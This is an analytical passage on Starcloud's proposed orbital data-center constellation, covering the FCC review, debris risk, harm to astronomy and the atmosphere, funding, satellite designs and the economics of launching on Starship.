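The result is a serious warning, but it doesn't include a timescale. "Runaway" in the model means growth over an infinite time, and the fragments might take decades or centuries to become a serious problem. Lewis also finds that above 500 km, the share of satellites that fail largely determines how many accumulate below the constellation. Reaching 99.9% would therefore raise the safe number of satellites, perhaps considerably.

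Lewis's earlier work with Donald Kessler, who first described the chain reaction of collisions, found that the objects in orbit in March 2025 already exceeded the runaway threshold at every altitude from 520 to 1,000 km. That range includes all of Starcloud's proposed orbits. But the earlier model assumed that no satellite could maneuver to avoid a collision, and Lewis now considers it too pessimistic.

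Other researchers worry about relying on avoidance maneuvers at all. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) notes that many simulations assume that working satellites avoid every collision. It proposes a "CRASH Clock", which estimates how soon a collision would become likely if satellites could no longer avoid one another, for example in a severe solar storm.

Gopalan and Honnappa modeled a more gradual failure, in which satellites get worse at avoiding collisions as fragments multiply, because each satellite has more warnings to handle at once. A shell can then settle into either of two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. Once it tips into the high-debris state, returning to the old launch rate does not reverse the change. In one of their examples, cutting the basic failure rate of maneuvers from 5% to 0.5% let operators launch 27% more satellites before the shell tipped,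 but it also raised the cut in launches needed to recover afterwards from 26% to 39%. The model is deliberately simple and does not show how close any real shell is to tipping.

### Approval in phases

The Secure World Foundation proposed approving the satellites in phases, with performance standards for each step. This is sensible because Starcloud has promised a 99.9% success rate for disposal but has not yet disposed of any satellites. However, the evidence would come slowly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 disposal in 1,000 fails, Starcloud would need about 3,000 disposals in a row without a failure. For 1 in 100, it would need about 300. Since the satellites are meant to last five years, the FCC would have to wait that long for the first normal retirements, or make Starcloud bring some down early.

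Gopalan and Honnappa found that the amount of debris stays small for a while after the launch rate has passed the tipping point, so a first phase that produced little debris would not prove that the next was safe. A standard based on disposal failures, lost contact and missed maneuvers would give earlier warning than one based on a count of fragments.

As a simpler safeguard, NASA suggested that satellites in large constellations descend under power and stay able to dodge other objects until they burn up or reach a very low altitude, such as 250 km. Lewis's model supports this, since constellations that keep control to the end can be larger before they pass a threshold. In July 2026 the FCC called NASA's suggestion premature because neither agency had defined a "large constellation", and it asked for more comments. The FCC's new rules still require a debris plan from every applicant, but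 the FCC no longer has to review the plan before granting a license. Starcloud's application generally stays under the old rules, so the FCC can still ask which of the company's two accounts of re-entry is correct.

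## April 2026: effects on astronomy and the upper atmosphere

On 13 April 2026 the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny Starcloud's application in its current form. It wanted the agency at least to wait for an independently verified study of the constellation's combined effect on optical, infrared and radio astronomy. It argued that the satellites would leave streaks in telescope images, glow in the infrared, emit radio noise and deposit metal in the upper atmosphere when they burned up. In May the society also asked the FCC to deny Blue Origin's application for 51,600 data-center satellites.

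The Society's arguments about crowding and money are weaker than its astronomical ones. It warned that Starcloud's orbits would criss-cross, causing frequent close encounters. But Starcloud's satellites would mostly cross the paths of other companies' satellites, because they would all cross the equator at about the same local time and travel in the same direction. The Society also wanted Starcloud to post the surety bond, partly to show that it could afford to dispose of its satellites safely, but the bond covers only missed launch deadlines.

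Its argument was stronger where it quoted Starcloud's admission that the system is "not economically viable at scale" without a dawn-dusk orbit. That makes it hard for Starcloud to move to an orbit that astronomers would prefer.

### Sunlit satellites at twilight

A satellite reflects sunlight, so it spoils an image when it is in sunlight and the telescope is in the dark. Many satellites in low orbits enter the Earth's shadow soon after nightfall, but Starcloud's would stay in sunlight almost all the time. The Society concluded that many observatories would see them lit all night.

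The satellites would be visible all night only at high latitudes in winter. Elsewhere, the Earth's rotation carries an observatory away from the line between day and night, and the satellites sink below the horizon while still in sunlight. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is surveying the southern sky for ten years, lies at 30 degrees south. In June, its sky is fully dark by about 18:30 solar time. A calculation from Starcloud's orbits puts the satellites no higher than 20 to 27 degrees above the horizon then. By 19:00 they would be too low for Rubin, which normally points no lower than 15 degrees, and they would return shortly before dawn. In December they would set before the sky was fully dark. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) also predicts the worst effects in winter, when part of such a ring of satellites would be visible all night poleward of 60 degrees.

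Most of the harm would therefore come at twilight, when astronomers search for some near-Earth asteroids. Asteroids whose orbits lie inside Earth's always appear near the Sun in the sky, as Venus does, so astronomers have to look for them low in the west after sunset or low in the east before sunrise. Starcloud's satellites would be in the same part of the sky.

Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers*, simulated a year of Rubin's observations with about a million data-center satellites in orbit, arranged as SpaceX had proposed. They moved the satellites along their orbits, picked out the sunlit ones that crossed the telescope's view, calculated how bright each would be and counted the pixels it would ruin. They repeated this with about 100,000 satellites, close to Starcloud's 88,000.

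In the smaller simulation, about 6,000 sunlit streaks crossed Rubin's images each night. Twilight images lost 2.3% of their pixels on average, and the worst image lost 87%. About 6% of all images contained a streak bright enough to saturate the detector. Discovering a new object in the solar system typically takes six observations. If all six were twilight images with the average loss, there would be a 13% chance that a streak hid the object in at least one of them.

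About 18% of images lost pixels in both simulations, although one had a tenth as many satellites as the other. A typical twilight image in the larger simulation had about 100 streaks, so a tenth as many satellites would still leave about ten.

These figures give only a rough idea of Starcloud's effects, because half of the simulated satellites were in orbits inclined by about 30 degrees, which Starcloud would not use. Jangid and colleagues found that the fewest sun-synchronous satellites were visible in July, during the southern winter, whereas Boley and colleagues expect winter to be the worst season. The two teams may have placed the orbits differently relative to the Sun.

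### How bright the satellites would be

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which brighter objects have lower numbers. If F₁ and F₂ are the amounts of light received from two objects, their magnitudes differ by

m₁ − m₂ = −2.5 · log₁₀(F₁/F₂)

A difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness, and a difference of five is a factor of 100. Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, has a magnitude of about −1.5. The faintest stars that most people can see under a dark sky are about magnitude 6.

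The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites at or below 550 km be fainter than magnitude 7. Above that altitude, the limit is 7 + 2.5 · log₁₀(altitude/550 km), which gives 7.1 at 600 km and 7.5 at 850 km. A higher satellite must be fainter because it crosses the sky more slowly and puts more light on each pixel. The limit keeps satellites invisible to the unaided eye and prevents false signals in the detectors of large telescopes. The union also recommends that satellites stay below 600 km, the lowest altitude in Starcloud's range.

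*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, March 2026) predicted that orbital data centers would be far brighter than any star. A 5 GW data center needs about 15 square kilometres of solar panels, or a square 4 km on a side. That is about 140,000 times the panel area of a recent Starlink satellite, so the data center should reflect about 140,000 times as much light, making it 13 magnitudes brighter. Starlink satellites have magnitudes of 6 to 7.5, so the data center would have a magnitude of −7 to −5.5. It would be brighter than Venus and look almost as wide as the Moon.

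This estimate is reasonable for the structure in Starcloud's 2024 white paper, but not for the satellites in its application. Boley and colleagues cite a letter of 17 September 2026 in which Starcloud told the FCC that each satellite would have an area of 1,320 square metres. That is close to the roughly 1,470 square metres of panels and radiator estimated earlier for a 200 kW satellite, and about 1/11,000 of the area Marcy assumed.

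The table uses Marcy's method for the smaller satellite, adjusted for its greater distance. It also uses the method of Boley and colleagues, who treat a satellite as a matte sphere that reflects a fifth of the sunlight that hits it.

| Estimate | Area of the satellite | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Marcy | 15 km² | −7 to −5.5 |
| Marcy's method, for Starcloud | 1,320 m² | 3.4 to 5.7 |
| Matte sphere, for Starcloud, directly overhead | 1,320 m² | About −1 to 0 |
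| Jangid and colleagues, for a 400 kW satellite | About 1,680 m² of solar panels | Typically 6, with flashes of 2 to 4 |
| Recommended limit at 600 to 850 km | Any | Fainter than 7.1 to 7.5 |

The brightness estimates for satellites of roughly Starcloud's size range over about seven magnitudes, a factor of more than 600. Marcy's method assumes that Starcloud would match the darkening SpaceX has already achieved, while the matte sphere represents a satellite with no special darkening. Brightness also depends heavily on the angle and finish of the surfaces, and Starcloud has not published enough about either. All the typical values are brighter than the recommended limit. By Marcy's method, the satellites would have to be 5 to 30 times dimmer to meet it.

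Unless Starcloud's satellites are darkened, they would change the look of the evening sky. Boley and colleagues calculated that about 7,100 of Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites would be in the sky and brighter than magnitude 5 at 18:00 on a winter evening at 30 degrees latitude. About 500 stars are that bright. Starcloud wants more satellites than Blue Origin, and each would be larger than the 800 square metres assumed in that calculation.

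### What darkening can do

Starcloud gave the subject one sentence in its application, promising to work closely with astronomers and use "established brightness mitigation measures". It named no measures and set no target. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a goal of magnitude 7 for the company's own data-center satellites, although most of its present satellites are brighter. Starcloud is not known to have replied to the Society's comments.

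The usual ways to make satellites look dimmer are dark coatings, sunshades and mirror-like films that reflect sunlight away from the ground. These work best on a satellite's body, which would be a small part of each Starcloud satellite. Solar cells are already dark because they have to absorb light.

Radiators are harder to darken. They are usually white or silvered to limit heating by the Sun. The 27°C radiator described earlier emits 827 watts per square metre from its two faces. A black face in full sunlight would absorb about 1,225 watts per square metre, so the radiator would heat the satellite instead of cooling it. Starcloud could put the radiators in the shade behind the solar panels, but then only one face could emit heat freely.

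Careful pointing is more promising. When a flat panel in a dawn-dusk orbit faces the Sun squarely, people on Earth's night side mostly see its unlit back. Jangid and colleagues assumed that operators would tilt the panels 20 degrees from the Sun toward the ground, as they often do while new panels produce more power than the satellite needs. Starcloud could avoid that tilt, though frames, edges and the satellite's body would still scatter some light.

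Pointing also works only while the operator controls the satellite. A dead satellite can tumble and flash as its panels reflect sunlight. Boley and colleagues add that satellites on their way up or down could vary widely in brightness, and Starcloud would have thousands of those at any time.

Jangid and colleagues suggest that astronomers could avoid some streaks by pointing telescopes east in the evening and west in the morning, but this would not help the twilight asteroid searches, which have to look toward the Sun. A recent study from the European Southern Observatory concluded that even if every satellite were made fainter than magnitude 7, ground-based astronomy could cope with only about 100,000 in total. About 15,000 active satellites were already in low Earth orbit in April 2026, so Starcloud's constellation alone would bring the total to about that limit.

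### Infrared and radio

Darkening a satellite in visible light does not reduce its heat. The Society warned that these "high-temperature radiators" could blind sensitive infrared telescopes, and that Starcloud had offered no binding limit on the heat they emit. "High-temperature" is misleading for panels at 27 to 60°C, but objects that warm glow most strongly at wavelengths of about 9 to 10 micrometres, which astronomers use to study the dust around young stars. Astronomers subtract the fairly steady glow of the air and the telescope at those wavelengths, but a bright object moving quickly across the image is harder to remove. Neither the Society nor Boley and colleagues, who raised the same concern, estimated how much data infrared telescopes would lose.

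Radio telescopes work day and night, so the ring of satellites would pass over them twice a day in every season. The Society objected to Starcloud's backup radio, but the company expects to use it rarely. The Society's better argument concerned noise from the satellites' computers, whose circuits leak radio waves as their currents switch on and off. In January, in comments on another FCC matter, the American Astronomical Society (2026) reported that LOFAR, a European radio telescope, had detected such leakage from Starlink satellites at 110 to 188 MHz.

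A satellite with around 200 data-center processors has far more electronics to shield than a communications satellite. Metal enclosures can block much of the leakage, so the noise does not necessarily grow in proportion to computing power. Starcloud could measure how much its H100 leaks in orbit, but is not known to have published the figures.

### What the FCC could require

The FCC may not think it can do much about how bright satellites are. On 9 July 2026 it approved Earendil-1, a satellite with an 18-metre mirror for shining sunlight on the ground at night. It ruled that light pollution and interference with telescopes were outside its authority, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* (2026). The FCC is therefore unlikely to refuse Starcloud a license because its satellites reflect sunlight.

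As a milder condition, the FCC could require Starcloud to sign a coordination agreement with the National Science Foundation, which funds many US telescopes. Some satellite companies have already signed such agreements at the FCC's direction. Starcloud's agreement could set a brightness target and require accurate position data so that observatories could plan around the satellites. The Society's comments did not propose a specific brightness limit.

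Olivier Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, told Scientific American that paying astronomers for lost observing time is useless when a telescope has missed a rare event, because the data are gone.

### What burning satellites leave behind

A satellite enters the atmosphere at nearly 8 km per second. The air in front of it heats up and melts or vaporizes the metal, mostly at altitudes of 50 to 80 km. Aluminum, the main structural metal in most satellites, reacts with oxygen to form aluminum oxide, or alumina. The finest particles can take years to sink through the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer.

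The Society cited work by Daniel Murphy and colleagues (2023), who sampled the stratosphere from a research aircraft. They found that about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained aluminum and other metals from re-entering spacecraft. They concluded that spacecraft already supplied more aluminum, lithium, copper and lead than meteors did.

Starcloud would add much more. The area-to-mass ratio in its debris report implies that a 1,320-square-metre satellite would weigh about 3 tonnes. SpaceX (2026) gave the FCC the same mass for its own 800-square-metre satellites. At 3 tonnes each, replacing 17,600 satellites a year would send about 53,000 tonnes into the atmosphere. The table is based on the assumption that 30% of that mass is aluminum.

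| Source | Total mass per year | Aluminum per year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural meteor dust | Roughly 10,000 tonnes | Roughly 100 tonnes |
| Starcloud's full constellation | About 53,000 tonnes | About 16,000 tonnes |

Estimates of the amount of meteor dust vary several-fold, but even by the high estimates, the dust contains far less aluminum than Starcloud's satellites would, because meteors are mostly rock and only about 1% aluminum.

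The effect on the atmosphere depends on how much of the metal becomes fine particles instead of larger droplets that fall quickly. The aluminum would produce about 30,000 tonnes of fine alumina a year if all of it took that form, or about 10,000 tonnes if a third did. Christopher Maloney and colleagues (2025), whom the Society also cited, modeled 10,000 tonnes a year from all re-entering satellites. In their model, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by up to about 1.5°C, and winds near the poles changed.

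The effect on ozone is more uncertain. Chlorine compounds can react on the surface of alumina particles and release forms of chlorine that destroy ozone. The loss depends on the particles' size, whether sulfuric acid coats them, and the slowly declining amount of chlorine left from banned refrigerants. The effect on the climate at ground level is also unclear, because the particles reflect some sunlight but also absorb heat. The Society added that the particles could form clouds and make the air less transparent for telescopes, but did not estimate by how much.

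### What rockets add

If each launch carried 100 tonnes, replacing Starcloud's satellites would take about 530 launches a year. A rocket of Starship's size burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch, which produces about 2,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2,250 tonnes of water. The launches would emit about 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Gas-fired power stations supplying the same 17.6 GW would emit about 60 million tonnes a year.

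Sky & Telescope's *SpaceX Aims to Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites* cites a 2025 study that found the opposite, that with current technology launch emissions would outweigh any carbon savings. Starcloud's plan relies on larger rockets and lighter satellites than those now in use. The comparison above also leaves out emissions from making the satellites, rockets and fuel.

The soot and water vapor that rockets release directly into the stratosphere may be a bigger problem than their carbon dioxide. Soot can remain there for years, compared with days or weeks near the ground. It absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which can change winds and ozone levels. Methane should burn more cleanly than the kerosene in many current rockets, but scientists have few measurements of the exhaust from large methane rockets in flight.

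The Society complained that Starcloud had filed no environmental assessment of its launches and re-entries. In July 2026 a coalition of environmental and scientific groups asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had reviewed their combined environmental effects, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*.

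## March to December 2026: money, satellites and rockets

While the FCC considered its application, Starcloud raised $420 million in two funding rounds less than five months apart.

Starcloud announced on 30 March 2026 that it had raised $170 million in a Series A round at a valuation of $1.1 billion. According to Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*, the venture capital firm Benchmark led an initial part of the round, then led an extension with EQT Ventures. EQT's wider group owns more than 70 data centers. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Starcloud, said the money would help design and build the next satellites and expand manufacturing.

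The second round, announced on 21 August, raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. It was led by Manhattan West, an investment firm that had also joined the March round. Nvidia and Cisco's investment arm were among the new investors. Starcloud had raised $450 million in total since 2024, according to its press release, so about $30 million came before March. The company said it would spend the new money on manufacturing, engineering work with Nvidia and "procurement of future launch allocation", meaning places on rockets.

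Both valuations include the money raised. Without the new $250 million, investors in August valued Starcloud at $2.05 billion, 86% more than in March, although it had launched nothing in between. Wayt and Hornstein's *Starcloud in Talks for $2.2 Billion Valuation as SpaceX Stirs Interest* reported talks at close to the August price only a month after the March announcement. BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026) linked investors' interest to SpaceX's stock market listing. Johnston told Payload in March that he could easily have raised three times as much because investors had so few orbital data center startups to choose from. The rounds show strong demand for Starcloud's shares but are much weaker evidence of demand for its computing.

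The money is also small compared with the plan. At the price Forethought used for computing hardware, the chips for one 200 kW satellite would cost about $5 million. The whole $450 million would buy chips for 88 satellites, a thousandth of the constellation, and leave nothing to build or launch them. But Starcloud may not have to buy all the chips. Johnston said in SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers* that customers could install their own hardware, much as they do when they rent space in data centers on Earth.

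### Starcloud-2

The plan for the second satellite has changed several times. In December 2025 Johnston expected it to have 10 kW of power. By March 2026 the plan was for 8 kW, a mass of 450 kg and a launch "later this year". In May the launch moved to January 2027, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. TNW reported that by August Starcloud had booked two of these satellites on rideshares in 2027, but it did not give a month.

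Together the two satellites would have 16 kW of power, around 200 times as much as Starcloud-1. On the ground, that would run about one and a half standard servers with eight H100 chips each.

According to the news outlet Payload, Starcloud-2 would carry a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, along with bitcoin-mining chips and an AWS Outposts server, which Amazon normally installs on a customer's premises. *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) also lists storage equipment and a data backup module. Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI, is an early customer, and Starcloud names Nvidia, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as partners. TNW reported that US government agencies would use the satellites for inference.

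The satellite's folding radiator, the company's first, will probably be the most useful test, because it will have to shed several kilowatts for as long as the chips run. SpaceNews described it as the largest commercial radiator of its kind to go to space. Payload called it the largest ever in orbit, which is unlikely, because a radiator at 27°C needs only about 14 square metres to shed 8 kW, by the method used earlier. That is a third of the area of one panel on the International Space Station.

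Johnston said Starcloud-2 would be the company's first satellite to earn more than it cost to design, build and launch. Much of that income would come from fees for carrying other organizations' instruments, known as hosted payloads. He said these fees would cover the whole cost of development. If so, they are a sensible way to fund Starcloud's tests, but they are little evidence of whether customers will pay for computing in orbit.

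He also told Payload that processing data collected by other satellites can be profitable at Falcon 9 launch prices, but that taking on computing work from Earth "does not work with Falcon 9 launch cost under any scenario". The 88,000 satellites are mainly for work from Earth, so even a very successful Starcloud-2 would leave the larger business untested.

### Starcloud-3 and the factory

The company wants to build Starcloud-3 satellites in large numbers. Each would have 200 kW of power and weigh 3 tonnes. Johnston described the satellite to SpaceNews as "solar panels, radiators, chips and two optical terminals". He said in March that the company had already welded together the frame of one.

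The jump from Starcloud-2 is large in weight as well as power:

| Satellite | Power | Mass | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | About 0.1 kW from its panels | 60 kg | About 600 kg |
| Starcloud-2 | 8 kW | 450 kg | 56 kg |
| Starcloud-3 | 200 kW | 3,000 kg | 15 kg |

Starcloud-2 is near the top of Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Starcloud-3 would weigh less than half his lowest figure per kilowatt. Some of the saving should come from size, because a large satellite does not need 25 times as many radios or flight computers as a small one. But panels and radiators grow with power, and they make up most of the satellite. At Turyshev's lowest figure, Starcloud-3 would weigh 6.8 tonnes and need more than twice as many launches.

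The company is preparing production lines in Woodinville, near Redmond. SpaceNews reported in March that the building was 3,000 square metres, but the August press release said 100,000 square feet, or about 9,300 square metres, so the plan may have grown. Johnston wants to make the satellites in-house because "the cost equation is brutal". The company had 13 employees in March, according to Payload, and 25 in August, according to TNW.

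Johnston's target is to build 100 satellites a week, a very large increase for a company that has built one. If each satellite lasts five years, building 5,200 a year would maintain only 26,000 in orbit, with 5.2 GW of power. Maintaining all 88,000 would require about 340 a week.

SpaceNews reported that Starcloud's long-term vision is to launch hundreds of satellites a month, adding tens of gigawatts a year. At 200 kW per satellite, even 900 a month would add only about 2.2 GW a year. Adding 10 GW a year would take more than 4,000 a month.

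Beyond Starcloud-3, the company still has in mind a version of the design in its 2024 white paper. Deutscher describes Starcloud-4 as a cylinder with container-sized computing modules and a 2.5-square-mile solar array. The array is more likely to be 2.5 miles (4 km) on each side, as in the white paper.

### A chip for space and a trip to the Moon

Starcloud-1 flew a modified version of a chip designed for use in buildings. Nvidia is now developing the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a version of its current AI hardware for use in orbit, and Starcloud expects to be one of the first to fly it. Johnston hopes to fly it in late 2028. According to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*, Nvidia had not yet built the module as of August.

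Starcloud's engineers are working out where to put the radiation shielding, how to protect the module from launch vibration, and how hot it can run, which determines the size of the radiators.

Johnston said that Nvidia invested because of the data from Starcloud-1 and did more technical checking than any venture capital firm. If he is right, Nvidia has seen records that Starcloud has not published. An informed investor's interest is some evidence in Starcloud's favor, though the reported $25 million is a small investment for Nvidia.

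Starcloud also plans a smaller project, a data-center demonstration around the Moon. Firefly Aerospace (2026), which builds rockets and lunar spacecraft, announced Starcloud as a customer for the demonstration on 30 September. Boyle (2026) reports in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* that Firefly's Elytra spacecraft would carry the prototype in 2028.

Processing data on the spot makes more sense at the Moon than in low Earth orbit, because sending large files across about 384,000 km takes big antennas or a lot of power. The test would also expose the hardware to more cosmic rays, because the Moon spends most of its time outside the Earth's magnetic field. The test would do little to show that Starcloud can build or run thousands of satellites.

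### Starlink lasers for 25 satellites

In its application, Starcloud named Starlink as one of four networks that might carry its data. On 26 May 2026 it announced a contract for more than 50 Starlink Mini Lasers, enough for two on each of at least 25 satellites. Starcloud expected to have the first in orbit within a year. It did not disclose the price.

Johnston plans to fit the lasers to every satellite from Starcloud-2 onward and expects to use most of this order on Starcloud-3 satellites. Even if all 25 satellites were Starcloud-3s, they would have only 5 MW of power in total.

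Each terminal can carry up to 25 gigabits a second over 4,000 km, and more over shorter distances. That is plenty for a chatbot, because a word takes only a few bytes and two hundred H100-class chips generating text would probably produce well under 1 gigabit a second. Sending up a new model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take a little over five minutes at 25 gigabits a second.

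The lasers would not make it practical to train a large model across many satellites. Inside a server, each H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the other GPUs, nearly 300 times the capacity of one laser terminal.

### The end of Falcon 9

Starcloud can design its own satellites but has to buy launches, and nearly all of its plans depend on two SpaceX rockets, Falcon 9 and Starship.

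Falcon 9 launched Starcloud-1 and should launch both Starcloud-2 satellites. Johnston said in August that SpaceX was due to retire the rocket in 2028 and that launches were already "pretty constrained". Payload reported that SpaceX had paused new rideshare bookings. Other satellite companies have started to reserve launch capacity early. Portal Space Systems, for example, bought an entire Falcon 9 for a mission in 2028.

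TNW reported that there were few alternatives that month. Blue Origin had not found out why its New Glenn rocket exploded, Vulcan was not flying regularly, and Rocket Lab had not yet brought its Neutron rocket to the launch pad. Cowboy Space decided to build its own rocket for its data-center satellites. The rocket is meant to be 86 metres tall, and the company aims to launch it for the first time in late 2028 (Wall, 2026, *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*), though new rockets often miss such dates.

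Johnston said that Starcloud can "tread water" by launching Starcloud-2 satellites on Falcon 9 until Starship is ready. This works only if Falcon 9 is still flying when Starship becomes available. He admitted that having no SpaceX launches in 2029 would be "challenging for us". By August, Starcloud had not said whether it held any launch contract beyond the 2027 rideshares, so part of the $250 million was for rockets it had yet to book.

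### What Starship has done so far

Starship has two stages. The Super Heavy booster lifts the rocket off the ground, and the upper stage, also called Starship or the ship, carries the cargo to orbit. Low launch prices depend on reusing both stages quickly, and SpaceX wants to do this by catching them with mechanical arms on the launch tower.

Starship's first 13 test flights, which began in 2023, were suborbital by design. Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September 2026. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the ship's six shut down early. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that SpaceX's webcast host announced that the ship would not go to orbit, but the controllers then reconsidered. The ship completed nearly two orbits and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, a new and larger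 type.

Flight 15, on 13 November, released 26 more. It was the first flight on which SpaceX planned to catch both stages, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The booster did not make it back to the tower. It came down in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX’s Starship Soars Into Orbit* (2026). The ship reached orbit at about 275 km and was to attempt its return after more than 22 hours, if controllers judged it healthy.

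Starship can now put satellites into orbit, which it could not do when Starcloud raised its money in August. SpaceX is not known to have flown any ship twice. In August, Musk expected the first reflight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

This record fits Johnston's timetable better than might be expected. In March he assumed that Starship would be ready to launch Starlink V3 satellites by early 2027 and would carry other companies' cargo 18 to 24 months later. Starship launched the first V3 satellites in September 2026, so by his estimate it would take its first outside customers between March and September 2028. That gap is only his estimate, though, and one early flight to a low orbit is much easier than a regular commercial service.

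### How many launches 88,000 satellites need

Starcloud's stated goal of 20 GW works out to about 227 kW for each of its 88,000 proposed satellites, somewhat more than the 200 kW planned for Starcloud-3. The 20 GW total is 1.25 million times the 16 kW the company has booked for 2027.

At 3 tonnes each, the 88,000 satellites would weigh 264,000 tonnes in total. A rocket carrying 100 tonnes per launch, Starship's usual design figure, would need 2,640 launches to put them all in orbit. Each satellite lasts five years, so replacing them would then take 528 launches a year, or about ten a week.

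Johnston is more optimistic. He told SpaceNews that one Starship could carry about 50 Starcloud-3 satellites, or 10 MW. Those would weigh 150 tonnes, so he seems to be counting on a later, more powerful version of the rocket.

The orbit pulls the figure the other way. A rocket that launches eastward gets a free push from the Earth's rotation, worth about 0.42 km per second at SpaceX's site in Texas. Starcloud's near-polar orbits run slightly westward, so the rocket loses the push and has to cancel some of the Earth's motion. Altogether this costs about 0.5 km per second. The rocket equation shows what that does to the cargo:

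Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed a stage can produce, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass before the burn and m₁ is its mass after. Starship burns roughly 1,500 tonnes of propellant with an exhaust speed of about 3.6 km per second, and its empty structure and landing fuel weigh roughly 170 tonnes. With 100 tonnes of cargo, it can add about 6.8 km per second to its speed. To add another 0.5 km per second, it has to cut its cargo to about 60 tonnes.

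That is the load for a near-polar orbit as low as 275 km. Carrying the satellites to 600 or 850 km would take another 0.2 to 0.3 km per second and reduce the cargo to between 40 and 50 tonnes. Starcloud could avoid most of this reduction because it already plans to release its satellites lower and let them climb with their own thrusters. If SpaceX's 100-tonne figure already applies to near-polar orbits, the loss from launching into a near-polar orbit disappears as well.

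SpaceX has not yet carried 100 tonnes to any orbit. Starlink V3 satellites weigh roughly 2 tonnes each, so Flights 14 and 15 each released about 50 tonnes. The rocket may be able to lift more, since a test flight need not carry a full load.

| Cargo per launch | Starcloud-3 satellites | Launches for 88,000 | Launches a year for replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tonnes (Johnston's estimate) | 50 | 1,760 | 352 |
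| 100 tonnes | 33 | 2,640 | 528 |
| 60 tonnes | 20 | 4,400 | 880 |

Starship made two orbital flights between January and early December 2026. Falcon 9, the most frequently launched rocket in the world, flew about 165 times in 2025, a rate SpaceX took 15 years to reach. Even with 100 tonnes per launch, Starcloud alone would need more than three times as many flights a year as Falcon 9 made in 2025, using a much larger rocket.

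The gap in mass is wider. A Falcon 9 can lift about 17.5 tonnes when SpaceX recovers the booster, so 165 flights could carry at most about 2,900 tonnes. Starcloud would have to launch 52,800 tonnes a year just for replacements.

A smaller constellation looks far more achievable. With 100 Starship flights a year, each carrying 20 satellites, Starcloud could keep 10,000 in orbit. Together they would have 2 GW of power, as much as several very large data centers on the ground. But 100 flights a year would still be a lot for SpaceX to provide to one outside customer, because it has its own satellites to launch.

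### SpaceX as supplier and competitor

SpaceX launches Starcloud's satellites and has agreed to supply their laser links, but it is also Starcloud's largest competitor. In November, SpaceX received permission to launch up to one million data-center satellites, AFP reported in *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026).

The two companies' satellites would be much alike. In March Musk described a SpaceX design with 100 kW for AI processors. By August, Deutscher reported, SpaceX was developing the AI1, about 70 metres across, with roughly the same computing capacity as Starcloud-3. SpaceX hopes to start mass production as soon as the end of 2027 and launches of data-center satellites as soon as 2028. Johnston hopes to get his first Starship flight in 2028 too.

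In May, Johnston told SpaceNews that he expected SpaceX to work mainly for its own AI business, xAI, and for Tesla, Musk's car company, while Starcloud would serve customers who want to run their own computers in orbit. The distinction is reasonable because a cloud company might prefer not to depend on a firm that trains competing AI models, and SpaceX may need all the computing it can launch.

But his answer deals only with competition for customers. Starcloud also has to compete for space on Starship, and SpaceX's demand for computing makes that harder, because SpaceX could fill those launches with its own satellites. At 3 tonnes each, a million SpaceX satellites would take 30,000 launches of 100 tonnes.

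SpaceX has launched internet satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, even though both compete with Starlink. Those orders were small, and SpaceX had Falcon 9 flights to spare. Starcloud would need hundreds of Starship flights a year while SpaceX was building a similar system of its own. Starcloud could probably buy a few launches, but for the full constellation, it would need SpaceX to have far more rockets than SpaceX wants for itself, or another company to build a rocket as large and cheap as Starship.

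## 2026: what outside studies say about cost

Starcloud told the FCC that orbit would be the most cost-effective place for computing this decade. The figures for its planned Starcloud-3 satellite allow a first test of that claim.

A 3-tonne satellite with 200 kW of power yields about 67 watts per kilogram. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching it costs $22.50 per watt. At $200 per kilogram, it costs $3. One watt used continuously for five years comes to 43.8 kWh, which costs about $2.63 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The saving on electricity therefore repays the launch only if the launch price is below

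$2.63 per watt × 67 watts per kilogram ≈ $175 per kilogram

The break-even price depends heavily on the satellite's weight and the price of electricity. If the satellite weighed 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, as Turyshev expects, the break-even price would fall to between $45 and $77. If electricity cost 25 cents, it would rise to about $730.

This calculation leaves out the cost of building the satellite and, on the ground, the costs of the building, the cooling, the electrical equipment and the wait for a grid connection. Turyshev puts ground facilities at $10 to $40 per watt, without the chips. That is far more than the electricity bill, but a data center building lasts 15 years or more and a satellite only five. Five years' share of the cost of a 15-year building is about $3 to $13 per watt. With electricity added, Starcloud could spend roughly $6 to $16 per watt on building and launching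 a satellite and still match the cost of a ground data center. For Starcloud-3, that is $400 to $1,060 per kilogram.

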